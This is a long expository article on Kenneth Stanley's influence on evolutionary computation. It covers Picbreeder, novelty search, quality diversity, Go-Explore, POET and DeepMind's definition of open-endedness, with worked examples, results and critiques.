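# Kenneth Stanley's influence on open-endedness research and on public ideas about serendipity

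## Picbreeder, novelty search and Stanley's students

Kenneth Stanley is a computer scientist who works on evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve a population of candidate solutions through repeated selection and random change. He earned his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2004 under Risto Miikkulainen and joined the University of Central Florida in 2006, where he ran the Evolutionary Complexity Research Group. In late 2016 Uber bought Geometric Intelligence, a start-up he had co-founded, and it became Uber AI Labs. He left both Uber and the university in 2020 to lead a team at OpenAI on open-endedness, the capacity of a process to keep producing new and interesting things without a set end. By 2025 he was senior vice president of open-endedness at Lila Sciences, an AI company. His early reputation rests on NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which he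 and Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT starts with very small neural networks and lets evolution add nodes and connections over generations.

Stanley is now better known for arguing that people seldom reach ambitious discoveries by aiming at them. The argument grew out of Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, and novelty search, a search algorithm that ignores its goal, both developed at the University of Central Florida.

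### Breeding pictures

The Picbreeder website opened on 1 August 2007. According to its About text, Jimmy Secretan, a graduate student, came up with the idea and spent over a year building the site with four other graduate students (Nick Beato, David D'Ambrosio, Adam Campbell and Adelein Rodriguez) under Stanley's supervision.

A visitor sees fifteen small images, picks the ones they like and presses a button. The program mates and mutates the chosen images and shows fifteen offspring. A small network draws each image. For every point, the network takes the horizontal and vertical coordinates and the distance from the centre, passes these through simple functions such as sines and bell curves, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Sines produce repetition and bell curves produce symmetry. NEAT mutates the networks and can make them more elaborate as breeding goes on.

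Before Picbreeder, Richard Dawkins had bred pictures by eye with the "biomorphs" of *The Blind Watchmaker* in 1986, Karl Sims had brought the practice into museums in the 1990s, and hobbyists had used NEAT to breed images from 2003. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) present branching as their own key idea. Any user can take an image that someone else has published and continue breeding it, while the original stays available to everyone. This matters because a single person usually tires after ten or twenty generations. The average session on Picbreeder also lasted about 20 generations, but the average published image had about 151 generations behind it, and 88.1 per cent of the images descended from an earlier published one.

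Stanley's own turning point came while he was using the site, in 2007 according to Quanta Magazine (2019). In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the slides of a 2014 talk, he recalls branching from an alien face that another user had bred, because he wanted more alien faces. Over some generations, the alien's eyes moved down the picture and became the wheels of a car. He reasons that he would never have picked the alien if he had been looking for a car, since it looks nothing like one. He would not have bred the alien himself either, so the discovery also depended on a stranger with different tastes.

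From this he drew the idea of the stepping stone, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable but often doesn't resemble it. His slides show the same pattern for a teapot, a skull, a penguin, a butterfly and several other well-known Picbreeder images. He concludes that people can find such things only if they aren't looking for them.

One car and a handful of pictures that Stanley selected himself are thin evidence for such a broad claim. Picbreeder's statistics partly support him. Most top-rated images did not have top-rated parents, so a site that kept only its popular images would have lost the ancestors of most of its later successes. But popularity was still of some use as a guide, since a top-rated image had on average 0.37 top-rated children, compared with 0.09 for images in general.

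Stanley and Brian Woolley ran a more direct test in 2011. They set images that users had bred as targets for an ordinary evolutionary algorithm and rewarded resemblance to the target. According to the student paper *NOVELEAT*, the algorithm could not recover the images at their original level of sophistication. Stanley blames the measure of progress, and adds that a more accurate image-matcher would do worse, because the ancestors of the skull do not look like a skull. The experiment is good evidence against using resemblance as a guide in this particular space of pictures. It does not test how a person with a goal in mind would search, and such a person might well see two low circles as possible wheels.

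### Deception, and a search without a goal

The general name for this problem is deception, which means that steps that raise the score lead away from the goal. David Goldberg introduced the term into the study of genetic algorithms in 1987, with a narrower technical meaning than Stanley and his co-author Joel Lehman give it.

For example, suppose a robot in a maze gets a higher score the closer it finishes to the exit, and one dead end stops just short of the exit, on the wrong side of a wall. Robots that drive into the dead end score very well. A robot that takes the true route has to move away from the exit first, so it scores badly until it has nearly solved the maze. Selecting robots by score therefore fills the population with robots stuck in the dead end and discards the ones on the true route.

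Lehman and Stanley, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed in 2008 to drop the score altogether. Their algorithm, novelty search, keeps the machinery of an evolutionary algorithm and changes only what it rewards:

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour as a few numbers. For the maze robot, these are the coordinates of the place where it stops.
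2. Find the k candidates whose behaviour lies nearest, looking both in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates, and take the average distance to them.
3. Let the candidates with the largest averages reproduce, with mutation.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its average exceeds a threshold, and go back to the start.

The novelty of a candidate x is thus

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

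where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours and dist is the chosen distance between two behaviours. The experimenters still check whether any candidate has reached the exit, but only to know when to stop.

Suppose k = 2 and robots are compared only with the archive, which holds three stopping places, (1,1), (2,1) and (1,2). The exit is at (2,3). Robot A stops at (2,2), 1 unit from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 1. Robot B stops at (5,5), 5 units from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 5. Novelty search ranks B higher, although a search by closeness to the exit would rank A higher, since A is 1 unit from the exit and B is about 3.6. If the threshold is 3, B enters the archive, which immediately lowers the novelty of stopping near it. A third robot stopping at (5,6) would have scored about 5.7 before B was added and now scores about 3.3.

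Lehman and Stanley answer the objection that there are endless ways to be different by arguing that the space of behaviours is often limited, even though the space of networks may be endless. Thousands of different networks, for example, will stop a robot in the same corner. NEAT also tries simple networks before complicated ones. Once the robots have used up the easy ways of hitting a wall, they have to avoid the walls to do something new.

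Lehman and Stanley credit earlier work that resembles parts of novelty search. Jürgen Schmidhuber, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others had already built learning systems that seek novelty out of a kind of artificial curiosity. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg had designed a selection scheme that rewards rare scores rather than high ones. The link between novelty search and Picbreeder is less clear than is usually claimed. In his 2014 slides, Stanley presents novelty search as a result of Picbreeder, but the 2008 paper cites no Picbreeder work. Its argument draws on biology, particularly on Michael Lynch and Thomas Miconi, who doubt that natural selection explains the growth of complexity in evolution. Stanley may well have had both Picbreeder and biology in mind, but the evidence for Picbreeder's influence is his later account.

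### The maze experiments

The 2008 experiments used mazes and a simulated robot with six range sensors, a rough compass pointing to the exit and a limit of 400 time steps. NEAT evolved the network that steered the robot. Lehman and Stanley ran three versions that differed only in their reward: closeness to the exit (fitness), novelty of the robot's stopping place compared with its 15 nearest neighbors, and a random number. Each version had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 robot trials per run. A medium maze had some misleading dead ends, while a hard one forced the robot through regions of much lower fitness before it could reach the exit.

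Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) repeats the same figures, so the two papers count as one result for these mazes. The later paper also adds tests, including a version of the hard maze with two outer walls removed.

| Maze | Runs per method | Solved with novelty | Solved with fitness | Solved with random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
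| Hard, two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not reported |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while fitness-based search, which rewarded approaching the exit, needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, fitness-based search did no better than chance, so its reward gave it no usable information there.

The last row, for the maze without outer walls, matters just as much. Novelty search almost always fails there, because a robot can be rewarded for novelty forever by wandering across the empty plain in slightly different directions. Fitness-based search fails too, as Lehman and Stanley point out, but novelty search's near-perfect record on the hard maze clearly depended a good deal on the walls.

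They also tested novelty search on a harder problem, teaching a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Over 50 runs, its walkers covered an average of 4.04 metres in fifteen seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those from fitness-based search. The best walker from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from fitness-based search covered 6.8. Nobody had designed the task to be deceptive, but a search that rewards distance can get stuck on robots that fall forward as far as possible.

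Lehman and Stanley write that novelty search has no tendency to refine a solution once it has found one, and they suggest passing its rough solutions to an ordinary objective-based search. They do not claim that novelty search is better in general. Jean-Baptiste Mouret, working separately, replicated the maze results in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. Novelty alone was fastest in his experiments too, but combining novelty with fitness gave more exact solutions.

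### What the critics found

The most serious technical objection to novelty search is that someone has to choose the behaviour space, the features by which the algorithm compares two candidates. When the task was to reach a place, Lehman and Stanley chose the place where the robot stops, which is a strong hint. In a test without this hint, they described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so that robots in quite different corners could look identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

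In *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011) worked out when novelty search should treat two candidates' behaviour as the same. It should do so when their descendants are likely to have the same fitness, because exploring from both would waste effort. If the likely fitness of their descendants differs, the algorithm needs to distinguish the candidates or it may discard the useful one.

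They tested this in a grid world small enough to calculate each cell's prospects exactly. When the behaviour description included three irrelevant points alongside the one that mattered, 29 of 70 runs failed within two million trials. Without the irrelevant points, the search took about 63,000 trials on average. The grid was symmetrical about one diagonal, so mirrored cells had equal prospects, and treating each pair as one behaviour cut the average to about 27,000. Then they folded the grid along the other diagonal. This reduced the behaviour space to the same size but grouped promising cells with poor ones, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

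Lehman and Stanley gave a partial answer in the 2011 paper. They described the maze robot by 200 positions along its path (400 dimensions), and novelty search still solved the hard maze with no significant loss in performance. Kistemaker and Whiteson attribute this result to the maze itself, where a robot's earlier positions largely predict its last one, so the extra detail adds little. In the medium maze, where the correlation is weaker, a description with eight positions did worse than one with only the final position. In a third, star-shaped maze, the eight-position description did better, and they could not fully explain why.

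They conclude that finding a good behaviour space may be as hard as solving the original problem. But they add that the experimenter needs to know only which features matter, not how those features affect success, which is less than the designer of a careful step-by-step objective has to know. Lehman and Stanley had themselves written in 2008 that the measure has to fit the problem and that setting up novelty search is not necessarily easier than setting up an objective. The criticism still holds, because even a search with no objective depends on its designer's opinion about what is worth noticing.

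Novelty search also has trouble with large solution spaces. In *When Novelty Is Not Enough*, Cuccu and Gomez (2011) found that novelty alone had no advantage over fitness in a much larger space, though it did help keep a fitness-based search diverse. Gomes (2013), who applied novelty search to robot swarms, notes that much of the search can go to regions that are new but useless, and lists several methods that combine novelty and fitness. Lehman and Stanley had proposed in 2010 to give no credit for novelty to candidates that fail a minimum requirement. All of these remedies make the search depend partly on the goal again, and they point towards quality diversity, the family of algorithms that look for the best solution of each of many different kinds.

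Novelty search always favours thinly visited regions, so if it runs for a long time in a bounded behaviour space, the points it visits should spread out until they cover the space more or less evenly. It then resembles uniform sampling of behaviours, which is different from sampling networks at random. Most random changes to a network lead to the same few dull behaviours, which is why random selection solved the hard maze only four times in 40. Novelty search also seems to change the kind of candidate that survives. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) argues that it favours evolvability, the capacity to produce varied offspring, even where the behaviour space has limits.

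### The people who carried the ideas on

Lehman, who like Stanley listed the Evolutionary Complexity Research Group as his address on the 2011 paper, is the co-author most closely tied to both the algorithm and the argument. He and Stanley later turned the argument into a popular book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015). D'Ambrosio's connection goes back to the graduate team that built Picbreeder.

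In 2009, Sebastian Risi applied novelty search to networks that keep learning during their lifetimes. Lehman and Stanley count this among the independent confirmations of their method, but its independence is questionable because Stanley's 2014 slides list Risi and Woolley among his collaborators. Mouret's replication is better evidence that the method worked for other researchers. Justin Pugh and Lisa Soros wrote with Stanley on quality diversity. Jeff Clune, who appears often in the later history, was Stanley's collaborator, not his student.

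Picbreeder also influenced projects outside the research group. Artbreeder, a website where users breed and share images, was originally called Ganbreeder and now takes its name from Picbreeder.

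## Quality diversity and exploration in reinforcement learning

Novelty search uses its archive mainly as a record of earlier behaviour and does not try to improve the candidates in it. Researchers in evolutionary computation, and later in reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards), began using the archived candidates as stepping stones to new ones. Most of them also reintroduced the objective.

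### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

In 2011 Lehman and Stanley used novelty search with local competition to evolve virtual creatures. This method rewards a candidate for being new and for outperforming the candidates that behave most like it. Justin Pugh, Lisa Soros and Stanley coined the name quality diversity (QD) for this kind of search and used it in the title of a 2016 article.

The best-known QD algorithm, MAP-Elites, came from outside Stanley's lab. Jean-Baptiste Mouret was working in Paris and Jeff Clune at the University of Wyoming. They knew Stanley's work well, though: Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, name novelty search with local competition as one of two algorithms that inspired theirs. MAP-Elites works like this:

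1. Choose a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features of interest, such as its height and weight. Divide each feature into ranges, which gives a grid of cells.
2. Generate some random candidates, measure them and put each in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
3. Pick an occupied cell at random and make an altered copy of its occupant.
4. Measure the copy's performance and features to find out which cell it belongs in.
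5. Store the copy if that cell is empty or holds something worse. Otherwise discard it. Go back to step 3.

*Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) points out that in novelty search with local competition, the groups of competing solutions form during the search and differ from run to run. The MAP-Elites grid stays fixed, so researchers can see which kinds of solution are still missing.

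Suppose a company invents restaurants and can test each idea for a rating from 0 to 10. It cares about three price bands and three neighbourhoods, so its grid has nine cells. After some searching, the grid holds these ratings:

| | Harbour | Old Town | Station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 6 | 7 | empty |
| Mid-priced | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Expensive | 9 | empty | empty |

Coverage is the share of cells that have an occupant, 6/9 or 67 per cent. The QD score is the sum of the occupants' ratings, 6 + 7 + 8 + 5 + 4 + 9 = 39. The company then reworks the expensive harbour restaurant into a cheap station café, which gets a 3. The café is rated lower than everything else in the grid, but it stays because its cell was empty. Coverage rises to 78 per cent and the QD score to 42. Next, a mid-priced Old Town restaurant rated 7 replaces the one rated 5, which raises the QD score to 44 but leaves coverage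 unchanged. A mid-priced harbour restaurant rated 7.5 would have a higher rating than most of the occupants, but the company discards it because that cell already holds an 8.

Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, describe coverage, QD score and the single best performance as the field's classic measures. The first two depend on how the designer draws the grid. If the company split every price band in two, its QD score could rise without any restaurant getting better, so scores are comparable only between searches on the same grid. QD therefore has the same problem as novelty search, in that someone has to choose the behaviour space.

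QD also differs from keeping a population varied. Many evolutionary algorithms raise the mutation rate when progress stalls, or favour unusual genomes, but Mouret and Clune observe that they still tend to converge early to one or a few good solutions. These algorithms use variety to find a single best solution, so they would probably replace the station café with yet another harbour restaurant. MAP-Elites compares the café only with other cheap places near the station.

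Keeping the café may also help the rest of the grid, because an altered copy of it can land in another cell. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment by Anh Nguyen and colleagues in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches for one cell each. The experiment is stronger evidence for Stanley's idea of stepping stones than the Picbreeder car is, because it includes a comparison with direct search.

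### The archive inside AlphaEvolve

By 2026 researchers had applied QD to robotics, video games, chemical synthesis and aeronautics. Anne and colleagues also list several QD methods for finding many different prompts that lead a language model to produce harmful content. Open-source libraries for QD include pyribs and QDax.

The most prominent recent use of quality diversity is in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs. AlphaEvolve draws earlier programs from a database, shows them to a large language model and asks for changes. It then runs and scores the changed programs and adds promising ones to the database.

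*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) states in a single sentence that its database uses an algorithm inspired by a combination of MAP-Elites and islands, which are populations that evolve largely apart from one another. It does not name the features of any grid. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes this lack of detail and describes the design of OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, which gives each island its own grid with features such as code complexity and difference from other programs. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses a similar design to evolve search-engine algorithms, arguing that a search that always altered its best program would quickly stagnate.

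AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications, so applying it twice to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method was the first improvement in 56 years among methods that also extend to larger matrices. Google has since made AlphaEvolve generally available to its cloud customers.

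It is hard to say how much of this success is due to MAP-Elites, since Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve also gets better as the underlying language model improves. AlphaEvolve shares with Stanley's work the practice of keeping different candidates as starting points, but every run has a fixed objective, the user's score, so it is not a search without goals. One finding fits his argument quite well. Even when Novikov and colleagues cared about a single score, optimizing for several often improved the result on that one. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores have different structures, which gives the language model more varied examples to work from.

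### Go-Explore

Some Atari games posed a problem for reinforcement learning similar to that of the deceptive maze. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make hundreds of precise moves between one reward and the next. Pitfall scatters 32 rewards over 255 rooms and takes away points for many ordinary mistakes, so earlier programs learned to stand still or move back and forth near the start.

Stanley worked on this problem at Uber AI Labs with Adrien Ecoffet, Joost Huizinga, Lehman and Clune. Their paper *Go-Explore* (2019) suggests two reasons why programs that seek out unfamiliar places still failed. The first is detachment, in which a program may leave one area half explored, wander into another and forget how to get back. The route to the first area is no longer new, so the program earns nothing for retracing it. The second is derailment, in which a program may try to return to a promising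 place but keep experimenting on the way, and one random move ruins a long, delicate route.

Go-Explore deals with both by storing places and going back to them. It shrinks each frame to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats frames with the same small image as one cell. An archive holds the best route found so far to each cell. Go-Explore picks a cell, favoring promising ones such as those it has seldom visited, returns there without exploring on the way, and then takes random actions for up to 100 frames. It adds new cells and better routes to the archive. This phase uses no neural network. In a second phase, a neural network uses the best routes to learn to play the game under random disturbances.

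Ecoffet and colleagues credit quality diversity (QD) with the idea of exploring from stored stepping stones, and they describe Go-Explore as an enhanced QD algorithm based on MAP-Elites. The main change is that Go-Explore continues from a place it has already reached, whereas MAP-Elites alters a stored candidate and runs it again from the beginning.

In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) improved the scores and added a new version. The table gives the finished players' average scores. "Map information" means that the experimenters defined cells by details such as the character's position and room number. The best earlier programs averaged about 11,600 points on Montezuma's Revenge and had never scored above zero on Pitfall under comparable test conditions.

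| Version | Way of returning | Map information | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Reset | No | 43,763 | No reward found |
| 2019 | Reset | Yes | 666,474 | 59,494 |
| 2020 | Reset | No | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| 2020 | Reset | Yes | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| 2020 | Learned | Yes | 97,728 | 20,093 |

The main objection to Go-Explore concerned its use of resets. It returned to a stored place by restoring a saved state of the game, and its first phase trained on a version of the game without randomness, while most competing methods had to handle randomness throughout. The first announcement of Go-Explore set off a debate about whether such resets were fair.

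Ecoffet and colleagues replied in 2019 that there are two kinds of problem. In some, a program has to learn in the real world, where it can't return to a saved state. In others, it can learn in a simulator, as most robots do at first, and only the finished behaviour has to cope with chance. Ecoffet and colleagues saw no reason to give up a simulator's advantages in the second kind. They also conceded a weakness, which they call the busy-highway problem. If traffic is perfectly predictable in training, Go-Explore will find a way to dash across the road and select it over the longer route across the bridge, and no later training can make the dash safe.

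The second reply was the version in the last row, which learns to travel back to a stored place instead of reloading it. It scored about eight times the earlier record on Montezuma's Revenge, though part of that lead may come from the map information. The archive therefore works without resets, but the highest scores depended on them. With the same map information, the resetting version scored roughly 18 times as much as this one on Montezuma's Revenge and five times as much on Pitfall.

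A simulated robot arm provides a cleaner test of the archive. The arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and earned a reward only when it succeeded. A program that used the same cells as Go-Explore, with a bonus for reaching rarely visited ones, found no reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions for all four shelves, and the trained robots succeeded in 99 per cent of trials. *TopoExplore* (2026) builds on the method, keeping Go-Explore's formula for choosing a cell and adding a second term based on the shape of the explored region.

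### POET

MAP-Elites and Go-Explore search within an environment that someone else has built. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), another Uber project that Stanley co-authored, describes an algorithm that also changes the environment. The team tested it on a simulated two-legged walker that crosses obstacle courses.

POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, POET can make altered copies of the course, perhaps with a wider gap or a higher stump. It keeps a copy only if the copy's first walker scores between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favors courses unlike earlier ones. Each walker trains on its own course. At intervals, POET tries the walkers on one another's courses, and if another walker does better on a course than its current walker, POET replaces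 the current walker with a copy of the better one. When the collection is full, POET removes the oldest courses.

Wang and colleagues then took three hard courses that POET had generated and solved, and trained new walkers directly on each. A walker needed 230 points to succeed. The best scores in five attempts per course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so they learned to go forward and then freeze in front of the first serious obstacle, a clear case of deception. A training programme that gradually raised the difficulty towards the same courses also failed on the hardest ones.

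This test resembles Stanley and Woolley's experiment with Picbreeder images, since both take something that an open-ended search has found and then try to reach it directly. It shows that POET finds solutions that direct training misses. It doesn't show that POET could solve a course that somebody else had picked, because POET chose its own targets. Each walker also had an ordinary objective, its score on its current course, though the collection as a whole had none.

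The inspirations Wang and colleagues list include novelty search with local competition, MAP-Elites and a method by Jonathan Brant and Stanley that evolves mazes and maze-solvers together. The swapping of walkers follows the Innovation Engine, the system from Nguyen's 2015 experiment, which evolved pictures for many categories at once and used a neural network to judge them. Successful pictures in one category often had ancestors in seemingly unrelated ones, much as on Picbreeder, where visitors did the judging.

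*Enhanced POET* (2020) acknowledges that the first version still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation. The new version ranks the same set of walkers on two courses and counts the courses as different if different walkers do well on them. This partly addresses the complaint about behaviour spaces, because the designer no longer has to list the features that make courses different. In 2026, Anne and colleagues adapted the measure to choose varied opponents in games such as cat-and-mouse.

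### DeepMind's generated tasks

DeepMind took the automatic generation of training tasks much further with XLand, a simulated 3D world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a combination of a landscape, a goal for each player and the behaviour of the other players. A proposed task enters training only if the agent still rarely scores high on it but usually beats a player who acts at random, and the random player does badly. The mix of tasks therefore changes as the agent improves. Training on a fixed mix did not succeed, while the final agent earned at least some reward on every evaluation task that a human could solve. It still failed some extra hand-designed tasks, including several that required it to build more than one ramp.

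AdA, a later DeepMind agent, also trained on a large pool of tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that on 30 hand-made tasks it had not seen before, AdA's scores rose over repeated attempts at about the same pace as human players' scores.

XLand's filter closely resembles POET's rule against courses that are too easy or too hard, and Stooke and colleagues produced some of their test landscapes by evolving landscapes and agents together. Resemblance alone does not prove influence, because matching difficulty to the learner is an old idea in teaching. Stronger evidence comes from a later paper co-written by Roberta Raileanu, who worked on XLand. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (Momennejad and Raileanu, 2026) groups POET and XLand as systems that accumulate stepping stones, and cites Lehman and Stanley for the concept. The paper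 shows how one XLand researcher saw the connection five years later, but it does not establish that any particular part of XLand came from POET, and the case for AdA is weaker still. POET and XLand also had different goals, since POET collects specialists and XLand's designers wanted one agent that could do everything.

### The curiosity tradition

Stanley had little influence on much of the work on exploration in reinforcement learning. Schmidhuber was publishing on artificial curiosity by 1991, 17 years before novelty search, and Oudeyer and colleagues developed related ideas for robots in the 2000s. Researchers call this approach intrinsic motivation, because the program generates part of its own reward.

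A common form gives a bonus for prediction error. The agent keeps a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its reward at each step is

total reward = reward from the task + β × prediction error

where β sets the weight of curiosity. A surprising room pays well at first and less once the model has learned it. The known flaw is the "noisy TV" problem: a screen full of random static never becomes predictable, so the agent may watch it forever. One remedy is to reward progress in prediction instead. If the error for a new room falls from 5 to 1, the agent earns 4. If the error for the static stays at 5, it earns nothing.

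Novelty search and curiosity bonuses both favour the unfamiliar, but novelty search compares the behaviour of whole candidates across a population, whereas a curiosity bonus usually rewards a single agent step by step. Bonuses for rarely visited states work like curiosity bonuses in this respect. Simply taking random actions resembles Stanley's work even less.

Before Go-Explore, programs using intrinsic motivation held the record on Montezuma's Revenge, and one of them finished the first level in a tenth of its runs. DeepMind's Agent57, which uses curiosity-style bonuses, surpassed human scores on the full set of Atari games in 2020, at about the same time as Go-Explore. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge this and say that Agent57 used a totally different method, but they add that its test conditions were easier and mostly predictable.

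The two traditions have borrowed from each other. Wang and colleagues credit novelty search's archive as the source of a 2018 curiosity method by Nikolay Savinov and others, which compares each new observation with a stored set of earlier ones. They also cite Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, a program that invents its own problems while learning to solve them, as an alternative to their approach in POET.

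## Open-endedness as a research field and a route to superhuman AI

The POET and XLand papers both call their systems open-ended. Stanley did much to bring that term into machine learning, but he did not coin it.

### Where the term came from

Evolution on Earth has kept producing new forms of life for billions of years. By the early 1990s, artificial life researchers were calling this open-endedness, but they could not reproduce it. Their simulated worlds, in which digital creatures competed and bred, soon stopped producing anything new. John Holland wrote about the perpetual novelty of biological evolution, and in 1992 Mark Bedau proposed "activity statistics" to measure how open-ended a simulated world is. Alastair Channon's simulated world Geb passed the highest level of Bedau's test. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) found this unsatisfying, because observers of such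 worlds saw creatures learn to chase each other or grow faster, but little else of interest.

In 2014 Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed four conditions that they thought any open-ended evolutionary system must meet:

1. Individuals have to satisfy some non-trivial minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. New individuals create new ways of satisfying that criterion.
3. Individuals decide for themselves how and where they interact with the world.
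4. Nothing limits, in principle, how large and complex individuals can become.

Trees and giraffes illustrate the second condition. Trees were a new way of surviving, and once they existed, giraffes could survive by eating from them. Conrad Waddington had speculated about such conditions in 1969, and Tim Taylor had tested Waddington's ideas in 2004. Soros and Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test their own version. They proposed the conditions as necessary, not as sufficient, so a world could meet all four and still stall. Stanley later loosened the third condition, allowing individuals to interact with all their counterparts where there is enough computing power.

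The conditions soon led to an algorithm, which Brant and Stanley introduced in 2017. In it, mazes and maze-solving robots could each reproduce only by meeting a minimal criterion set by the other. The method was one of the inspirations for POET.

Stanley, Lehman and Soros wrote their 2017 essay for programmers in general, and its subtitle calls open-endedness "the last grand challenge you've never heard of". They write that their own algorithms, novelty search and quality diversity, stop producing anything interesting within days, because a maze or a walking robot offers only so many possibilities. A stronger system would have to invent new problems as well as new solutions. They also connect the subject to AI, arguing that open-ended evolution produced human intelligence and might do so again in a computer, and that open-endedness may be part of what intelligence is, since people constantly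 invent tasks for themselves.

Stanley, Lehman and Clune made the case for open-ended search at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in a 2019 tutorial titled *Recent Advances in Population-Based Search for Deep Neural Networks*. The tutorial's other two topics were quality diversity and compact ways of encoding large networks.

Workshops also spread the term. Artificial life conferences hosted meetings on open-ended evolution in 2015 and 2016, and Stanley and Soros gave a talk at the 2016 meeting on the role of subjectivity in judging open-endedness. Agent Learning in Open-Endedness, a workshop held at the machine-learning conferences ICLR in 2022 and NeurIPS in 2023, brought the term to reinforcement learning. The workshop's name is weak evidence of Stanley's influence, since the term had already been in use for 30 years.

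### DeepMind's definition

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, tried to make the term precise. All eight worked at Google DeepMind. In their definition, a system produces a series of artifacts, which may be designs, scientific papers or strategies for a game. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts uses them to predict a later one, artifact T. Write ℓ(t, T) for the error of that prediction and E for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two requirements:

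- **Novelty:** for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. However much the observer has seen, something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- **Learnability:** for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series always makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

Suppose a student reads another laboratory's papers in order, and her error in predicting a paper is its position in the sequence minus the number of papers she has read. After two papers, her error is 3 for the fifth paper and 7 for the ninth, so the later paper is more surprising. After four papers, her error for the fifth falls to 1, so the extra reading helps her predict it. The laboratory is open-ended for her as long as later papers are harder to predict and further reading keeps reducing her error.

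The noisy television that can trap curious agents fails the test. The observer can learn that every pixel is random, but no frame is harder to predict than another, so there is no novelty. If somebody keeps switching the television to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, the observer may keep being surprised, but the earlier kinds don't help it predict the next, so the series isn't learnable.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets the definition of open-endedness. The artifacts are the successive strategies it reached during training. They include winning moves that professionals would hardly ever play, and people who study them get better at Go. AlphaGo had one fixed objective, to win, but the definition concerns only a system's output, so it doesn't matter whether the search inside has a goal.

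Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer and the time span. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy would find nothing new in AlphaGo, and an average player would at some point stop learning from it. DeepMind's AdA agent kept producing new abilities for about a month of training before it levelled off, so Hughes and colleagues call it open-ended for that period.

In Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026), Stanley instead describes open-endedness as a divergent search that keeps producing interesting discoveries indefinitely, and ideally more interesting ones as it goes on. AlphaGo fits this description poorly because its training converges on better play at a single game. Stanley's description also includes the word "interesting", which Hughes and colleagues leave out of their formula. They let an observer's interests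 determine which errors count in ℓ. For example, a student may care a great deal about a paper's method and ignore its font. Open-endedness can be measured once someone has chosen ℓ, but that choice raises the same difficulty as choosing a behaviour space for novelty search.

### The argument about superhuman AI

Hughes and colleagues use the definition to argue that artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI) must be open-ended, and that training ever larger models on fixed data won't produce it. Their reasoning runs as follows:

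1. ASI, by definition, does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match.
2. People and societies gain knowledge and technology through open-ended invention, so ASI must be capable of it too.
3. A foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks, usually learns from a fixed dataset. Anyone who could model that dataset would eventually find nothing new in the model's output.
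4. A bigger dataset is unlikely to solve this. Good human data may soon run out, and people seldom record in full how they arrived at a discovery. Surprising an observer also requires adapting to what that observer has already seen.
5. The fastest route to ASI is therefore to combine foundation models with algorithms that propose ideas, test them and learn from the results.

They accept that, once ASI exists, some finite amount of data will have been enough to train it. They doubt only that anyone could collect that data efficiently in advance.

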